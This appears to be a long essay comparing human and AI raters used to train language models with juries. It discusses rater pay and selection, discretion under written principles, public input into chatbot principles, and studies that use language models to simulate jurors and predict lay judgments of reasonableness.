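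In *Autorubric* (2026), researchers trained a small open model on about 320 prompts, with an average of seven or eight expert-checked yes-or-no criteria per prompt. The AI grader cost about $12 for the whole run, enough to pay the lowest-paid Community Alignment rater for 26 minutes. The average score rose from 0.774 in the first pass through the data to 0.825 in the third, then fell. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), training with rubrics worked significantly better than training on a grader's overall rating of each answer.

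Unlike a reward model's single number, a rubric helps show why an answer scored well. People can still disagree about what matters, though. Another lawyer might think the time limit matters most, and if only one lawyer writes the rubric, that disagreement won't be visible. Some criteria also remain standards that raters have to interpret. After Mercor cancelled her first project, Katya rated conversations between a chatbot and real users, many of whom seemed to be practising their English in Malaysia and Vietnam. She had to judge, among other things, whether the chatbot's tone was appropriate.

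### Who the raters are and what they earn

Mercor reports that about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week. bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes a workforce that includes laid-off professionals, underemployed writers, people with full-time jobs who want extra income, and recent graduates with advanced degrees. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reported in August that many are training systems to do their own kind of work. One worker, Katya, took the job after AI had automated much of her previous one. An AI interviewed her, she had to install monitoring software, and nobody told her whose system she was training.

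Pay varies widely. Zhang and colleagues' raters earned between $28 and $90 an hour, depending on their country and education. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reported that recruiters were advertising that rate for attorneys in October. On 4 December, AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* listed 3,988 open roles with a stated hourly rate. Its typical rates for work in law, medicine and finance open to US residents ranged from $24 on one platform to $300 on another. Advertised rates don't show how many hours of work people get; Katya's first project, for example, stopped after two days.

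*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, describes much worse conditions among American data workers, including low wages, unpaid training, time pressure and unclear performance measures. A union has an interest in finding bad conditions, just as a job board does in advertising high pay. Time pressure could also affect the quality of the data, because hurried raters are less likely to reread an answer.

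Nobody outside AI companies can say what a typical rater earns or which instructions they follow. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* gave Anthropic no points for disclosing its main sources of human data, its instructions to raters or their pay, though it noted that the company publishes wellbeing standards for crowd workers. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani et al., 2025) found that most or all developers were persistently opaque about data labour. Stanford's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025) reported that companies averaged only 40 points out of 100 for overall transparency in the next year's index.

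## Raters and jurors compared

Courts and AI companies both ask people to apply loosely worded standards on behalf of everyone else. They differ in how they choose those people, what they show them and what they do with the answers.

### Who chooses them and what they are told

An American court draws potential jurors at random, and each side can then remove some of those it expects to vote against it, but neither can pick the jurors it wants. An AI company, by contrast, picks all its raters. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues point out in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) that one of the four criteria OpenAI used to select contractors for InstructGPT was agreement with its own researchers.

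Selecting raters for their agreement with the researchers is like a judge testing potential jurors on sample cases and keeping those who decide as she would. A company can reply that it hires raters to apply its policy, not to represent the public. That is a good answer when raters check whether a summary leaves something out. But when they judge whether a joke is offensive, selecting them this way partly determines the result in advance.

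Lawyers for both sides can argue over the wording of a jury instruction, and an appeal court can order a new trial if the instruction misstates the law. Raters' instructions are often private, and some have left as much to judgment as the phrase "reasonable care" does. Anthropic wrote that it had largely let the crowd workers who produced its 2022 data "use their own intuitions" about what was helpful or harmful. It hoped that data from a varied crowd would be about as useful as a smaller dataset with more checking.

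Written principles have since replaced part of this work. Nicholas Caputo's *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that the public can understand and debate such principles much more easily than "opaque choices by crowdworkers". This is true of the text of the principles, but a person or a model still has to apply them to each answer.

### How much the principles leave open

Buyl and colleagues use the term "alignment discretion" for the freedom that raters, human or AI, have to decide which output is better. They borrow the idea from legal philosophers such as H.L.A. Hart and Ronald Dworkin, who argued about how much freedom judges have when the law is unclear. Suppose a user tells a chatbot that he is tired and can't concentrate. Under its principles, the chatbot should be accurate, refer him to an expert and avoid frightening him. A rater who puts accuracy first may choose a different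 answer from one who puts his peace of mind first, and both can say they followed the principles.

To measure this freedom, the researchers took the harmlessness half of Anthropic's 2022 data and a second public dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF. They asked the AI model GPT-4o to compare each pair of answers under 21 principles, one at a time. There are three possible results:

- The principles agree: at least one favours an answer, and none favours the other.
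- The principles conflict, so a rater has to decide which matters more.
- No principle favours either answer, so a rater can choose freely.

The principles conflicted in only 15 to 20 per cent of pairs. When they agreed on a choice, human raters still went against them in 28.9 per cent of those pairs in Anthropic's data and 14.4 per cent in the other dataset.

Buyl and colleagues call these choices arbitrary and compare current practice to a "kangaroo court". That is too harsh, because Anthropic's raters had never seen the 21 principles, which other researchers wrote later. The results also depend on how GPT-4o interpreted each principle. When Buyl and colleagues tested GPT-4o as a rater, it went against the agreed principles less than 1 per cent of the time, but it was largely agreeing with its own interpretations. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, another 2024 model, went against the agreed principles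 in 9.3 per cent of pairs in Anthropic's data.

Ordinary inconsistency probably explains some of the gap too. The agreement rate among InstructGPT's contractors is consistent with each rater departing from the usual answer in about 16 per cent of comparisons. A figure of 14.4 per cent is therefore unsurprising, but 28.9 per cent is harder to explain by inconsistency alone.

When principles conflicted in Anthropic's data, raters sided most with rejecting conspiracy theories, avoiding racism and sexism, and rejecting cruelty. They sided least with being helpful, being obedient and protecting free speech, which fits this half of the data's focus on avoiding harm rather than being helpful. No principle won every time. This order of priorities emerged from thousands of separate choices, without anyone having decided on it.

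The reward models that the researchers trained on these choices learned the order fairly well, ranking about 14 to 21 per cent of pairs of principles differently from the human raters. But the language models trained with those reward models ranked 44 to 71 per cent of pairs differently; a random order would average 50 per cent. This may be weak evidence about the training, which barely changed the models' results. One of them, a small version of Llama 3, went against the agreed principles in about two thirds of the pairs in Anthropic's data. This is worse than chance, so the model may have been unable to handle the question. AI companies have since replaced all the models in the study.

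### What they see and how they answer

A jury hears two opposing sides, each of which can question the other's witnesses. A rater typically reads a prompt and a few answers, and nobody argues for any of them. A rater may make more than a thousand comparisons, while a juror usually decides one case. Raters can therefore compare many similar cases, which is one of the advantages Solomon sees in judges.

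Raters also judge an answer before anyone has acted on it, so they can't be misled by knowing how things turned out. But this also makes it harder for them to recognize harm, which is why OpenAI stopped asking its contractors to predict it.

The pairwise comparison resembles the proposal by Sunstein and colleagues that jurors should rank a company's conduct against example cases, since neither requires a shared scale. However, a jury that ranks a case for punitive damages has already found the company liable, and so has judged its conduct unacceptable. A rater who compares two answers records no such judgment. Suppose a user with chest pain asks for advice, and one answer recommends a nap while the other recommends a nap and herbal tea. A rater may think both are dangerous but still has to choose one, and the reward model learns to score that answer higher. The model's scores reflect which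 answers people prefer, but no score marks the point at which an answer becomes acceptable.

Every format leaves something out:

| Form of answer | What it cannot express |
| --- | --- |
| General verdict | How bad the conduct was, or which failure decided the case |
| Pairwise comparison | Whether either answer is acceptable, or how much better the winner is |
| Rank among example cases | How far apart two neighbouring cases are, or that the examples are in the wrong order |
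| Rating from 0 to 6 | Whether two people mean the same thing by a 4 |

None of them records a reason, unless someone asks for one separately.

### Deciding alone or together

Raters usually work alone, so they don't hear why others chose differently. The developer combines their choices statistically, and a single rater among thousands has almost no effect on a reward model, whereas a single juror in the United States can block a conviction for a serious crime.

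Experiments with online juries give some idea of what discussion would add. In 2020, Jenny Fan and Amy Zhang proposed that "digital juries" of users should decide which posts a social network removes. They recruited 82 people and put them in groups of six. Participants saw three procedures: the platform announced and explained its decision, the jurors voted without talking, or they discussed the post in a chatroom for at least four minutes before voting.

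Participants thought juries were fairer, more trustworthy and more legitimate than the platform's own decision, though no more effective. Fifty-five per cent liked the platform's decision least of all the procedures. Participants thought juries that talked showed more care than juries that only voted, and they disagreed about whether a jury's decision should be binding or advisory. The study measured what people thought of the procedures, so it can't show that four minutes of talk led to better decisions.

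People who only read about such juries are less impressed. In *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes*, Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues (2022) showed American Facebook users a series of decisions about posts and told them that a paid contractor, an algorithm, a panel of experts or a jury of users had made each one. Users found expert panels more legitimate than juries or algorithms, but whether they agreed with the decision mattered more than who had supposedly made it. Taking part in a jury may therefore improve people's opinion of juries more than reading about one does.

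Another experiment, *Can Online Juries Make Consistent, Repeatable Decisions?*, tested whether the same group would decide similar cases the same way. The researchers changed the participants' pseudonyms between cases so that they didn't realize they had already worked together. The juries were as consistent as individuals, but partly because discussion strengthened the view that most members held at the start (group polarization). Combining people's views without discussion made the decisions less consistent. Consistency helps a company that wants a clear training signal, but a group can be consistent because its minority has stopped arguing.

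Some large platforms have used volunteer juries for real decisions. Between 2012 and 2014, the Chinese social network Weibo randomly assigned volunteers to committees that voted and commented on reported posts, according to *The Effects and Non-Effects of Social Sanctions from User Jury-Based Content Moderation*. On the Chinese shopping site Taobao, volunteers have judged disputes between buyers and sellers. These volunteers can be biased towards their own side of the market, and Kwan, Yang and Zhang found in *Crowd-judging* that adding more jurors may not be an efficient remedy. A larger group of jurors or raters averages out individual quirks but not a bias that most members share.

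Discussion among raters can at least separate mistakes from genuine differences, as it did when the *ToxiREX* raters reviewed their answers together.

### Should raters have a right to dissent?

An acquittal stands even if the jurors ignored the law, and a court can't punish them for it. But if a rater prefers an answer that the guidelines reject, the company can discard the rating and stop giving her work.

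A quality check that measures agreement between raters can remove a minority's views even if nobody intends it to. Suppose raters all agree on half of the comparisons and split 75 to 25 on the other half, always in the same two camps. A rater from the larger camp agrees with a randomly chosen colleague 87.5 per cent of the time, and one from the smaller camp 62.5 per cent of the time. If the company drops everyone who agrees with colleagues less than 70 per cent of the time, it loses the whole minority. The remaining raters agree on everything, so the check appears to have improved the data.

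The reasoning in *Bushell's Case* is also a good argument for protecting raters. A checker can't be sure that a rating is wrong, because the choice alone doesn't show whether the rater was careless, defied the guidelines or read the answer differently. The guidelines may also conflict, leaving no correct choice to enforce. And dissent can reveal a bad rule, as acquittals did under America's mandatory death-penalty laws.

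But acquittals are final mainly to protect the accused from the state, and a rating puts nobody's liberty at risk. A jury that nullifies can only spare the defendant, whereas a rater who rejects the guidelines might teach a system to explain how to make a weapon, and the victims would have had no say. A juror must also persuade the other jurors or at least face them, while a rater may be the only person who judges a prompt. She could be rejecting the guidelines out of conscience, prejudice or a wish to finish early.

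A narrower right would avoid most of these dangers. Companies could let raters mark a rating as disagreeing with the guidelines and explain why, without risking their pay or future work. The company would keep the record but decide whether to train on the rating. This would resemble a judge's right to publish a dissent more than a jury's power to acquit, because the rater could object but not change the result.

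### Who can challenge the result, and how far it reaches

A court announces its verdict in public, and the losing side in a civil case can appeal. A user who gets a bad answer from a chatbot can complain about the answer but has no way to find out which ratings led to it.

Publishing principles lets people challenge them. OpenAI publishes its Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) compares the need for the Spec to the need for both a written constitution and case law, because general principles can't anticipate every situation. Anyone at the company can propose a change, and a group from several departments approves the final version. Outsiders can comment, and OpenAI says their feedback has led to many changes. But they have no vote, and no independent body can overrule the company.

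A jury's verdict binds only the parties, and the next jury never hears about it. A single rating hardly matters, but the pattern of ratings affects how the system answers every later user, including in situations that no rater considered. Buyl and colleagues point out that legal precedents develop gradually, which leaves time to correct them, whereas a new model repeats its judgments across millions of conversations at once. A mistake that raters share may harm each user only slightly and still do more harm in total than a jury's mistake, which can ruin one person. However, the company can correct the raters' mistake for everyone in the next version.

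### Simulated juries

If people will never agree about what is offensive, somebody has to choose whose opinion counts. An ordinary classifier, a program that sorts comments into categories such as toxic and harmless, is trained to match the most common view among its raters, which leaves this choice implicit. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) built a classifier that requires its user to make the choice explicitly.

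That person fills twelve seats by describing who should sit in each, for example a conservative man or a Black woman. The computer picks raters from its data who fit the descriptions. It uses each rater's past ratings and background to predict how toxic they would find a new comment on a scale from 0 to 4, and averages the twelve predictions. It repeats this with other matching raters until it has 100 juries, then takes the median of their averages.

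The data came from 17,280 people who rated 107,620 social media comments, with five raters for each comment. The system's predictions of individual ratings were off by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary classifier. A version given only each person's group memberships was off by 0.81. Most of the improvement came from modeling individuals, which is a good reason not to assume that all members of a group think alike. The ordinary classifier was especially bad at predicting the views of Black raters, with an average error of 1.12, which the new system reduced to 0.65.

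Gordon and colleagues then asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries, and 16 gave usable answers. The moderators' juries had 2.9 times as many non-white members and 31.5 times as many non-binary members as the original pool of raters. On average, these juries reversed 13.6 per cent of the ordinary classifier's decisions about whether a comment was toxic. Reversals were more common on divisive comments. Two raters picked at random disagreed 46.4 per cent of the time about comments whose classification changed, and 37.2 per cent of the time about the rest.

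Some of the reversals would probably have happened even if the moderators had chosen juries that exactly matched the original raters, because the new system also predicted ratings more accurately. Its error in predicting the average rating of existing groups of ten raters was 0.27, compared with 0.41 for the ordinary classifier.

The system also differs from real juries in important ways. American courts don't reserve seats by race, and *Batson* forbids lawyers to remove jurors because of it. In this system, one person chooses the whole jury and could fill it with racists. Gordon and colleagues suggest publishing each jury's composition so that the people affected can object, and they compare such an objection to a *Batson* challenge. The simulated jurors don't deliberate, so the result is closer to a jury's first ballot than to its verdict. The people whose votes the computer predicts can't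 change their minds or refuse to take part in a particular case.

### Asking the public to write the principles

Companies can also involve the public earlier, by asking people what the principles should be. In 2023, Anthropic and a non-profit, the Collective Intelligence Project, asked 1,002 American adults to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. The sample was representative by age, sex, income and region, but it excluded people who had never heard of generative AI. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how 1,127 proposals and 38,252 votes became a set of principles.

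The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and rules that this kind of training could not implement, leaving 275 statements. A computer sorted the participants into two groups whose members voted similarly. For each statement, the researchers multiplied the share of one group that agreed by the share of the other that agreed. They then took the highest-scoring statements until they had as many separate ideas as Anthropic's own principles contained. The lowest qualifying score was about 0.72.

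Suppose one group contains 70 per cent of the participants and the other 30 per cent. These two statements would have different fates:

| | Larger group agrees | Smaller group agrees | Everyone together | Score | Included? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First statement | 100% | 60% | 88% | 0.60 | No |
| Second statement | 86% | 86% | 86% | 0.74 | Yes |

The first statement is more popular overall but loses because the smaller group is divided over it. The method is therefore stricter than a simple majority vote but less strict than a jury's unanimity rule. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* describes the exercise as a kind of majority rule, which is partly accurate because a minority too small to form its own group gets no special protection.

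About half of the ideas in the public's principles also appeared in Anthropic's. The public put more emphasis on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities, and more often said what a chatbot should do rather than what it should avoid. The researchers trained two models that differed only in their principles. The model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias in all nine categories they tested and did equally well at language and mathematics. When they asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained why the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer.

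Huang and colleagues had no direct test of how well either model followed its principles. They also didn't ask the public what should happen when two principles conflict, which left the hardest decisions to the model. The exercise had little effect on Anthropic's products. When Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, it said it had added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights.

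OpenAI worked in the other direction, from particular cases to principles. *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that about 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where people were likely to disagree. They ranked four answers to each prompt and explained their choices. OpenAI had generated three of the answers to reflect different realistic opinions, so participants had more varied options than raters usually get.

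An AI model then read the Model Spec and ranked the same answers. People agreed with its ranking about 80 per cent of the time. Most disagreements were about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The figure depends on how the model interpreted the Model Spec, which OpenAI acknowledges is open to different readings.

The researchers turned these disagreements into proposed changes, some with a model's help and some by reading participants' explanations themselves. Their own reading showed that participants wanted the chatbot to recognize indirect signs of suicidal intent, a preference the model-assisted method missed. OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest. The changes included new wording about political content, according to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025). LLMBase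 reports that OpenAI did not adopt participants' preferences for allowing erotica and political content tailored to particular audiences.

OpenAI had reason to be cautious, because participants judged single conversations and might not have considered what would happen if a campaign used the system to send tailored messages to millions of voters. A jury has the same weakness, because it sees one case and not the effects of a general rule. But OpenAI never asked participants about the final proposals, so nobody knows whether this argument would have changed their minds.

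### Objections to the comparison

Raters work, directly or through a contractor, for the company whose product they judge. Jurors and judges are paid too, jurors a small fee and judges a salary, but they are independent because the government can't dismiss them for a decision it dislikes. Raters' lack of this protection is a strong objection to comparing them with jurors under current practice, but not under every possible arrangement. The people who took part in Anthropic's and OpenAI's exercises, for instance, had no continuing job to lose, and a company could ask an outside body to choose its raters and protect them from dismissal.

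The law often treats words as conduct, which weakens a second objection, that raters differ from jurors because they judge text rather than what someone did. Rane (2024), in *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI*, argues that developers should aim for systems that behave as a reasonable person would, and draws many of her examples from contracts. Courts interpreting a contract ask how a reasonable person would have understood what was said, even if the speaker privately meant something else.

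Rane also cites a Canadian tribunal that held an airline liable for false information from its chatbot. The chatbot had told a grieving customer that he could claim a reduced fare after his trip, and the tribunal found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to ensure the chatbot was accurate. AI systems now also take actions, such as changing files or sending messages. Under the Model Spec, they should keep such actions proportionate and prefer reversible ones. A rater who applies that guidance is judging something very close to reasonable care.

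Raters still differ from jurors because reasonable care depends on the circumstances, and a rater knows few of them. The jurors in Menlove's case heard that he had been warned over five weeks and had built a chimney through the hay. A rater who reads a question about storing hay may not know whether the person asking has neighbours.

The most serious objection to the comparison is that raters' decisions bind nobody, including the company that hires them. The company can discard their judgments, outvote them with an AI grader or rewrite the principles. Juries also influence many people they don't bind, since parties settle cases by predicting what a jury would do. But parties pay attention to that prediction because a jury, unlike raters, could impose its decision on them.

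A company could promise to accept the decisions of a public panel, but it could then use the panel to avoid blame, as Gordon and colleagues warn platforms might do with simulated juries. The company would still build the system, choose which questions to put to the panel and profit from the result, so it should remain responsible for the harm the system does.

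## Language models as predictors of lay judgment

A judge deciding whether reasonable people could disagree about a case usually has only her own impression of what other people think. Surveys are slow, and a mock trial can cost tens of thousands of dollars. Language models have learned from large amounts of text in which people blame, excuse and complain about one another, and developers have trained them further on raters' judgments. A model may therefore be able to predict what ordinary people would call reasonable, and generating a prediction takes seconds and costs almost nothing.

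Arbel (2025), in *The Generative Reasonable Person*, tested this idea and proposed uses for it. His main example is *Leonard v. PepsiCo* (1999), about a television advertisement that offered prizes for points earned by buying Pepsi. The prizes shown included a fighter jet worth about $23 million, which a customer tried to claim. Judge Kimba Wood dismissed the customer's case because "no reasonable, objective person" would have taken the advertisement as an offer. She may well have been right, but Pepsi was aiming the advertisement at teenagers, and she had no evidence of how they understood it.

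Asking a model about the jet today would prove little, because the case is in many textbooks and the model could repeat the ruling. Arbel needed a test that was harder to pass from memory.

### Three experiments repeated with models

Arbel repeated three published experiments with models in place of people. No information carries over from one session with a model to the next unless someone supplies it, so he could treat each session as a separate participant and randomly assign it to one version of a case. He ran each experiment with and without personas, such as a 61-year-old Hispanic homeowner who leaned Democrat. In total, he collected nearly 10,000 decisions from eight models, including GPT-5 Chat and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the first two experiments, he mainly checked whether changing the case moved the models' answers in the same direction as people's.

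The first was Jaeger's experiment on companies that had left out a precaution. These are the effects on the negligence score, which runs from 0 to 21, with personas in use:

| Change to the case | Effect on people | Effect on models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90 per cent of others would take the precaution, instead of 10 per cent | +4.98 | +9.71 |
| The precaution is worth its cost, instead of too expensive | +1.11 | +4.41 |

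What others would do affected the judgments of both people and models more than cost did, though one of the seven models in this experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro, didn't fit the pattern. Arbel thinks the models learned this from the way people talk about carelessness, because legal textbooks put more emphasis on costs. Both effects were larger among the models than among people, especially the effect of cost, which was clear among the models but too small to be statistically significant among people.

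Arbel suggests that people may care a little about cost and that Jaeger's sample of 99 was too small to show it. But Jaeger's second experiment found no effect even with a much larger difference in cost, which counts against this explanation.

The second experiment came from the legal scholar Roseanna Sommers. A customer buys something mainly to earn reward points for a trip, and plans to give the product itself to charity. In one version the clerk lies about what the product is, and in the other he lies about the points. People rated how much the lie mattered to the customer and how far he had consented to the purchase, both from 1 to 7:

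| | People | Models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Importance of the lie about the product | 5.46 | 5.00 |
| Importance of the lie about the points | 6.31 | 6.41 |
| Consent after the lie about the product | 3.68 | 2.08 |
| Consent after the lie about the points | 4.72 | 2.42 |

People thought the lie about the points mattered more, but they also thought the customer had consented more when he was told that lie. Legal doctrine would suggest the opposite. Seven of the eight models reproduced each half of the pattern, but the difference in consent ratings was only a third of a scale point, compared with about one point among people. The models also rated consent far below the middle of the scale in both versions, while people rated it above the middle when the lie was about the points. A judge who asked the models whether most people would say the customer in that version had consented would probably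 get the wrong answer.

In the third experiment, a company charged a customer $2.99 every time it processed a payment. A flyer had promised no fee, but the fine print allowed one. All eight models rated the fee highest on enforceability, lower on consent and lowest on fairness. Lay people and legally trained people had both given the same order, so it doesn't show whose views the models reflect. Five models gave ratings closer to the lay averages, and three gave ratings closer to those of legally trained people. If each model were equally likely to fall on either side, there would be more than a one-in-three chance of at least five falling on the lay side.

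Arbel concludes that models are better at predicting "what tends to matter" than how much it matters. His results support this, but all three experiments had been in print for years before the models came out, so the training data may have included the findings. He accepts that he can't completely rule this out. Predicting the results of unpublished experiments would be a better test.

### Close averages and uniform answers

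Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco, in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, asked for quantities instead of verdicts. They used the thirteen questions about legal disputes from Tobia's 2018 study and added twelve of their own. About half of their 500 participants gave the reasonable amount for each, and the rest gave the ideal amount. The researchers also put the questions about reasonable amounts to 26 models, 20 times each. On many questions the typical answers were close, but these are some of the larger differences:

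| Reasonable amount | People's median | Models' median |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Minutes for a traffic stop | 12 | 15 |
| Weeks before a criminal trial | 6 | 12 |
| Days the government can detain an immigrant in order to deport them | 10 | 90 |
| Share of profits a car maker spends on extra safety features | 15% | 5% |
| Months an employer can stop a former employee working for competitors | 6 | 12 |

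Patel and colleagues think the models did "fairly well" and write that none of the models' averages was "wildly divergent" from people's. That is hard to accept for immigrant detention, where the models' median was nine times the human median. A randomly chosen model answer to that question would be higher than a randomly chosen person's about 94 per cent of the time.

The distribution of the models' answers differed from people's by a statistically significant amount on 23 of the 25 questions, but the two were very far apart on only four. With hundreds of answers on each side, even a modest difference can be significant. The tests also counted 20 answers from the same model as if they came from 20 independent participants.

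The researchers noticed that the models' answers often favoured the government or companies. Another possible explanation is that the models were recalling legal rules. American immigration law generally gives the government 90 days to deport someone after a final order, and some states treat 24 hours as normal notice for a landlord's visit. The models answered 24 hours to the landlord question almost every time. Patel and colleagues doubt that the training data contains answers to their questions, but it probably contains something close to an answer for these two. A model that gives the legal rule may be helping a tenant, but it isn't predicting what people who don't know the rule would say.

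The models also agreed with one another far more than people did. At least half of their answers on traffic stops were exactly 15 minutes, and at least half put the price of a demonstration permit at $50. People's answers typically differed from their median by 3 minutes on traffic stops and $75 on the permit. Models and people differed significantly in how much their answers varied on 20 questions, usually because the models' answers were more uniform. Immigrant detention was an exception, with much more variation among the models. Training on raters' judgments may contribute to the models' uniformity by amplifying narrow majorities.

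Uniform answers are a serious problem for a judge because she often needs to know how much people's answers vary, rather than the average, to decide whether reasonable people could disagree. Suppose a driver complains that the police held him for 14 minutes. At least half of the people in the study named a shorter time as reasonable, but no more than a quarter of the models' answers were shorter. If people treat their figure as a limit, half the public would side with the driver, and only about one in 4,000 randomly chosen juries would start with nobody on his side. A judge who relied on the models could conclude that hardly anyone would object and take the question away from the jury. Asking the models another thousand times would give her a more precise estimate of their typical answers, but no more information about how much people disagree.

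Patel and colleagues also found that, across all 25 questions, the models' answers were slightly closer to those of men, white people, people aged 45 or over and people with at least a bachelor's degree. The differences were 0.10 standard deviations for sex, 0.20 for age, 0.22 for ethnicity and 0.25 for education, all small by social science standards. They were statistically significant, but the researchers had generated thousands of random combinations of the same answers, which makes significance easy to reach. The groups of people also differed significantly from one another on only three questions. The evidence that the models' answers are closer to those of these groups is therefore much weaker than the evidence that their answers are too uniform.

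### Models as jurors

Personas might restore some of the missing disagreement if models could predict how different people would answer. Harrington and Stillwell (2026), in *Michael Scott Is Not a Juror*, first asked models to invent realistic jurors. One was a 102-year-old who worked part-time as both a marine biologist and a DJ. Another was the main character of the television comedy *The Office*, a white man in his forties who managed a paper company in Scranton, Pennsylvania.

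The researchers then asked hundreds of people to rate how incriminating four pieces of evidence were, on a ten-point scale, and gave three models the same people's demographic profiles. GPT-4.1's ratings were off by 2.52 points on average, Gemini 2.5's by 2.93 and Claude Sonnet 4's by 3.36. People's own ratings differed from their group's average by 2.03 points, so guessing that average for everyone would have been more accurate than any of the three models. Claude's ratings were usually too low and Gemini's too high, and some models were less accurate for people with low incomes, people with less education and ethnic minorities. Harrington and Stillwell got better results when they trained an open model on the mock jurors' answers, which suggests that training on people's answers helps more than supplying their demographic profiles.

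Even a model that rates the evidence much as people do may predict the wrong verdict. In *LLMs as Jurors*, Sun, Zappalà and colleagues (2025) repeated a mock-jury experiment about sexual assault with three models, including GPT-4o. The models put the probability of guilt at 64 per cent on average, compared with 59 per cent for people. But they returned guilty verdicts only 21 per cent of the time, compared with 49 per cent for people, so the models apparently required much more certainty before convicting. They shared some of people's biases, such as judging white defendants more harshly than Black ones, but were more suspicious of long delays in reporting the crime, which had hardly affected people.

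*When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (Wu, 2026) is a larger study that used newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. It had 20 models play jurors with different political views in 500 invented criminal cases. Simulated conservative jurors were harsher than liberal ones, and jurors tended to be more lenient towards defendants from backgrounds like their own. Hearing the defendant's statement made no difference in about 70 to 80 per cent of decisions. When it did, it made 15 of the 20 models harsher on average.

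Wu points out that research on human jurors has found similar patterns. But the models' instructions included each juror's political leaning, so their answers may reflect a stereotype. The comparison relied mostly on general findings from earlier research, which can't show whether real conservatives would have convicted these particular defendants.

Unlike the studies above, *12 Angry AI Agents* (Ersoz, 2026) had simulated jurors deliberate. It gave models the roles from the film *12 Angry Men*, in which one juror slowly persuades the other eleven to acquit. Seventeen of the 18 simulated juries failed to agree. With GPT-4o, only about one vote changed per deliberation. Llama-4-Scout jurors changed their votes more often, especially when told to keep an open mind, and produced the only acquittal.

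A real jury that starts at eleven to one usually ends up agreeing with the eleven, so the film is a poor standard of comparison. The models didn't match real juries either, because the lone dissenter hardly ever gave in. The instructions may partly explain this, since they gave each juror a personality, biases, arguments to make and, in most runs, a starting vote. Ersoz attributes the rigidity of GPT-4o's jurors to heavier training on human feedback, but the two models differ in many other ways, and he ran each condition only three times.

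In October 2025, the University of North Carolina held a mock trial with ChatGPT, Claude and Grok as the jury. UNC School of Law's *AI Jury Finds Teen Not Guilty in Mock Trial* (2025) describes the case, in which a Black 17-year-old was accused of helping to rob a younger student by standing behind him in a threatening way. ChatGPT first favoured conviction but changed its answer after the three systems exchanged arguments, and they unanimously acquitted. The trial was modelled on a real case in which a judge quickly convicted the boy and an appeal court upheld the conviction. One trial with law students playing the witnesses can't show that the real judge was wrong, and it is even weaker evidence of what a human jury would have done.

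A model can also decide cases well but predict people poorly. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 American federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. Sympathy for the defendant had influenced the judges, but GPT-4o followed precedent and ignored how sympathetic the defendant seemed, as students had done. Ignoring sympathy may be good in a judge, but it would make a model worse at predicting jurors, whom sympathy sometimes influences.

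### A check on the judge's intuition

Arbel wants courts to use models much as they use dictionaries, as a starting point they can depart from. He thinks this would make judges more candid. If simulated consumers had often been misled, a judge who wrote that no reasonable person could be misled would have to explain why she disagreed or admit that she was making a policy choice.

Arbel expects models to be most useful where a legal question depends on what people actually believe, such as whether a label would mislead ordinary shoppers. When the Federal Trade Commission reviewed its policy on "Made in the USA" labels in 2020, it relied on a roughly 25-year-old survey of the public. A quick test with models could have helped it decide whether to pay for a new one. A tenant who can't afford a mock jury could also use models to test a landlord's claim that damage went beyond normal wear and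 tear. Negligence is harder, because reasonable care depends partly on what people should do. In negligence cases, Arbel would use models as evidence of lay opinion and leave the decision to people.

In many of these cases the realistic alternative is one judge's guess, so a model can be useful without being as good as a survey. But it is more useful for revealing disagreement than for confirming agreement, because simulated people tend to agree even when real people don't. If simulated people split over the fighter jet, the judge has a reason to doubt her confidence and to look for better evidence or let a jury decide.

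A litigant could also try a hundred prompts and show the court only the answer that best supports their case. Arbel would require courts that use models to disclose the model, the prompt and the personas, and to let each side propose alternatives. Litigants should also have to disclose the attempts that didn't support their case.

### Why a prediction lacks a verdict's authority

Suppose a future model predicted 95 per cent of civil verdicts correctly. Lawyers would have good reason to consult it before settling a case, since a settlement takes effect only if both sides agree. But if a judge skipped the trial and entered the predicted verdict, a shop might have to pay an injured shopper because twelve people would probably have blamed it, although no jurors had heard its witnesses or taken responsibility for the decision.

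A model that predicted verdicts accurately would still not have a jury's powers. At the North Carolina event, the law professor Eisha Jain doubted that an AI juror would ask why a case was in criminal court at all. A model might learn to predict that jurors would ask this and acquit, but only an acquittal by real jurors would prevent a second trial.

Joseph Kennedy, the law professor who designed the mock trial and had defended the boy in the real case, pointed out that most American defendants accept a plea bargain and never see a jury, so for them the alternative to an AI trial may be no trial. He also wondered whether people who had spent ten years taking medical and financial advice from AI would regard it as a legitimate judge. He still thinks humans should decide criminal cases, because people want and need other humans to judge them when their liberty is at stake.

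People could give an AI system authority over some disputes, for example by agreeing in advance to accept its decision, as they already do with private arbitrators. Its authority would then come from their agreement and would hold even if a jury would have decided differently.

Replacing verdicts with predictions would also make the predictions worse over time. A model reflects the attitudes in its training data, and Arbel warns of a "democratic lag" when public attitudes change. A jury chosen this year can decide that shops should clean up spills faster than people once expected. If courts relied on a model instead, they would keep applying the older expectation, with no new verdicts to show that it was out of date.
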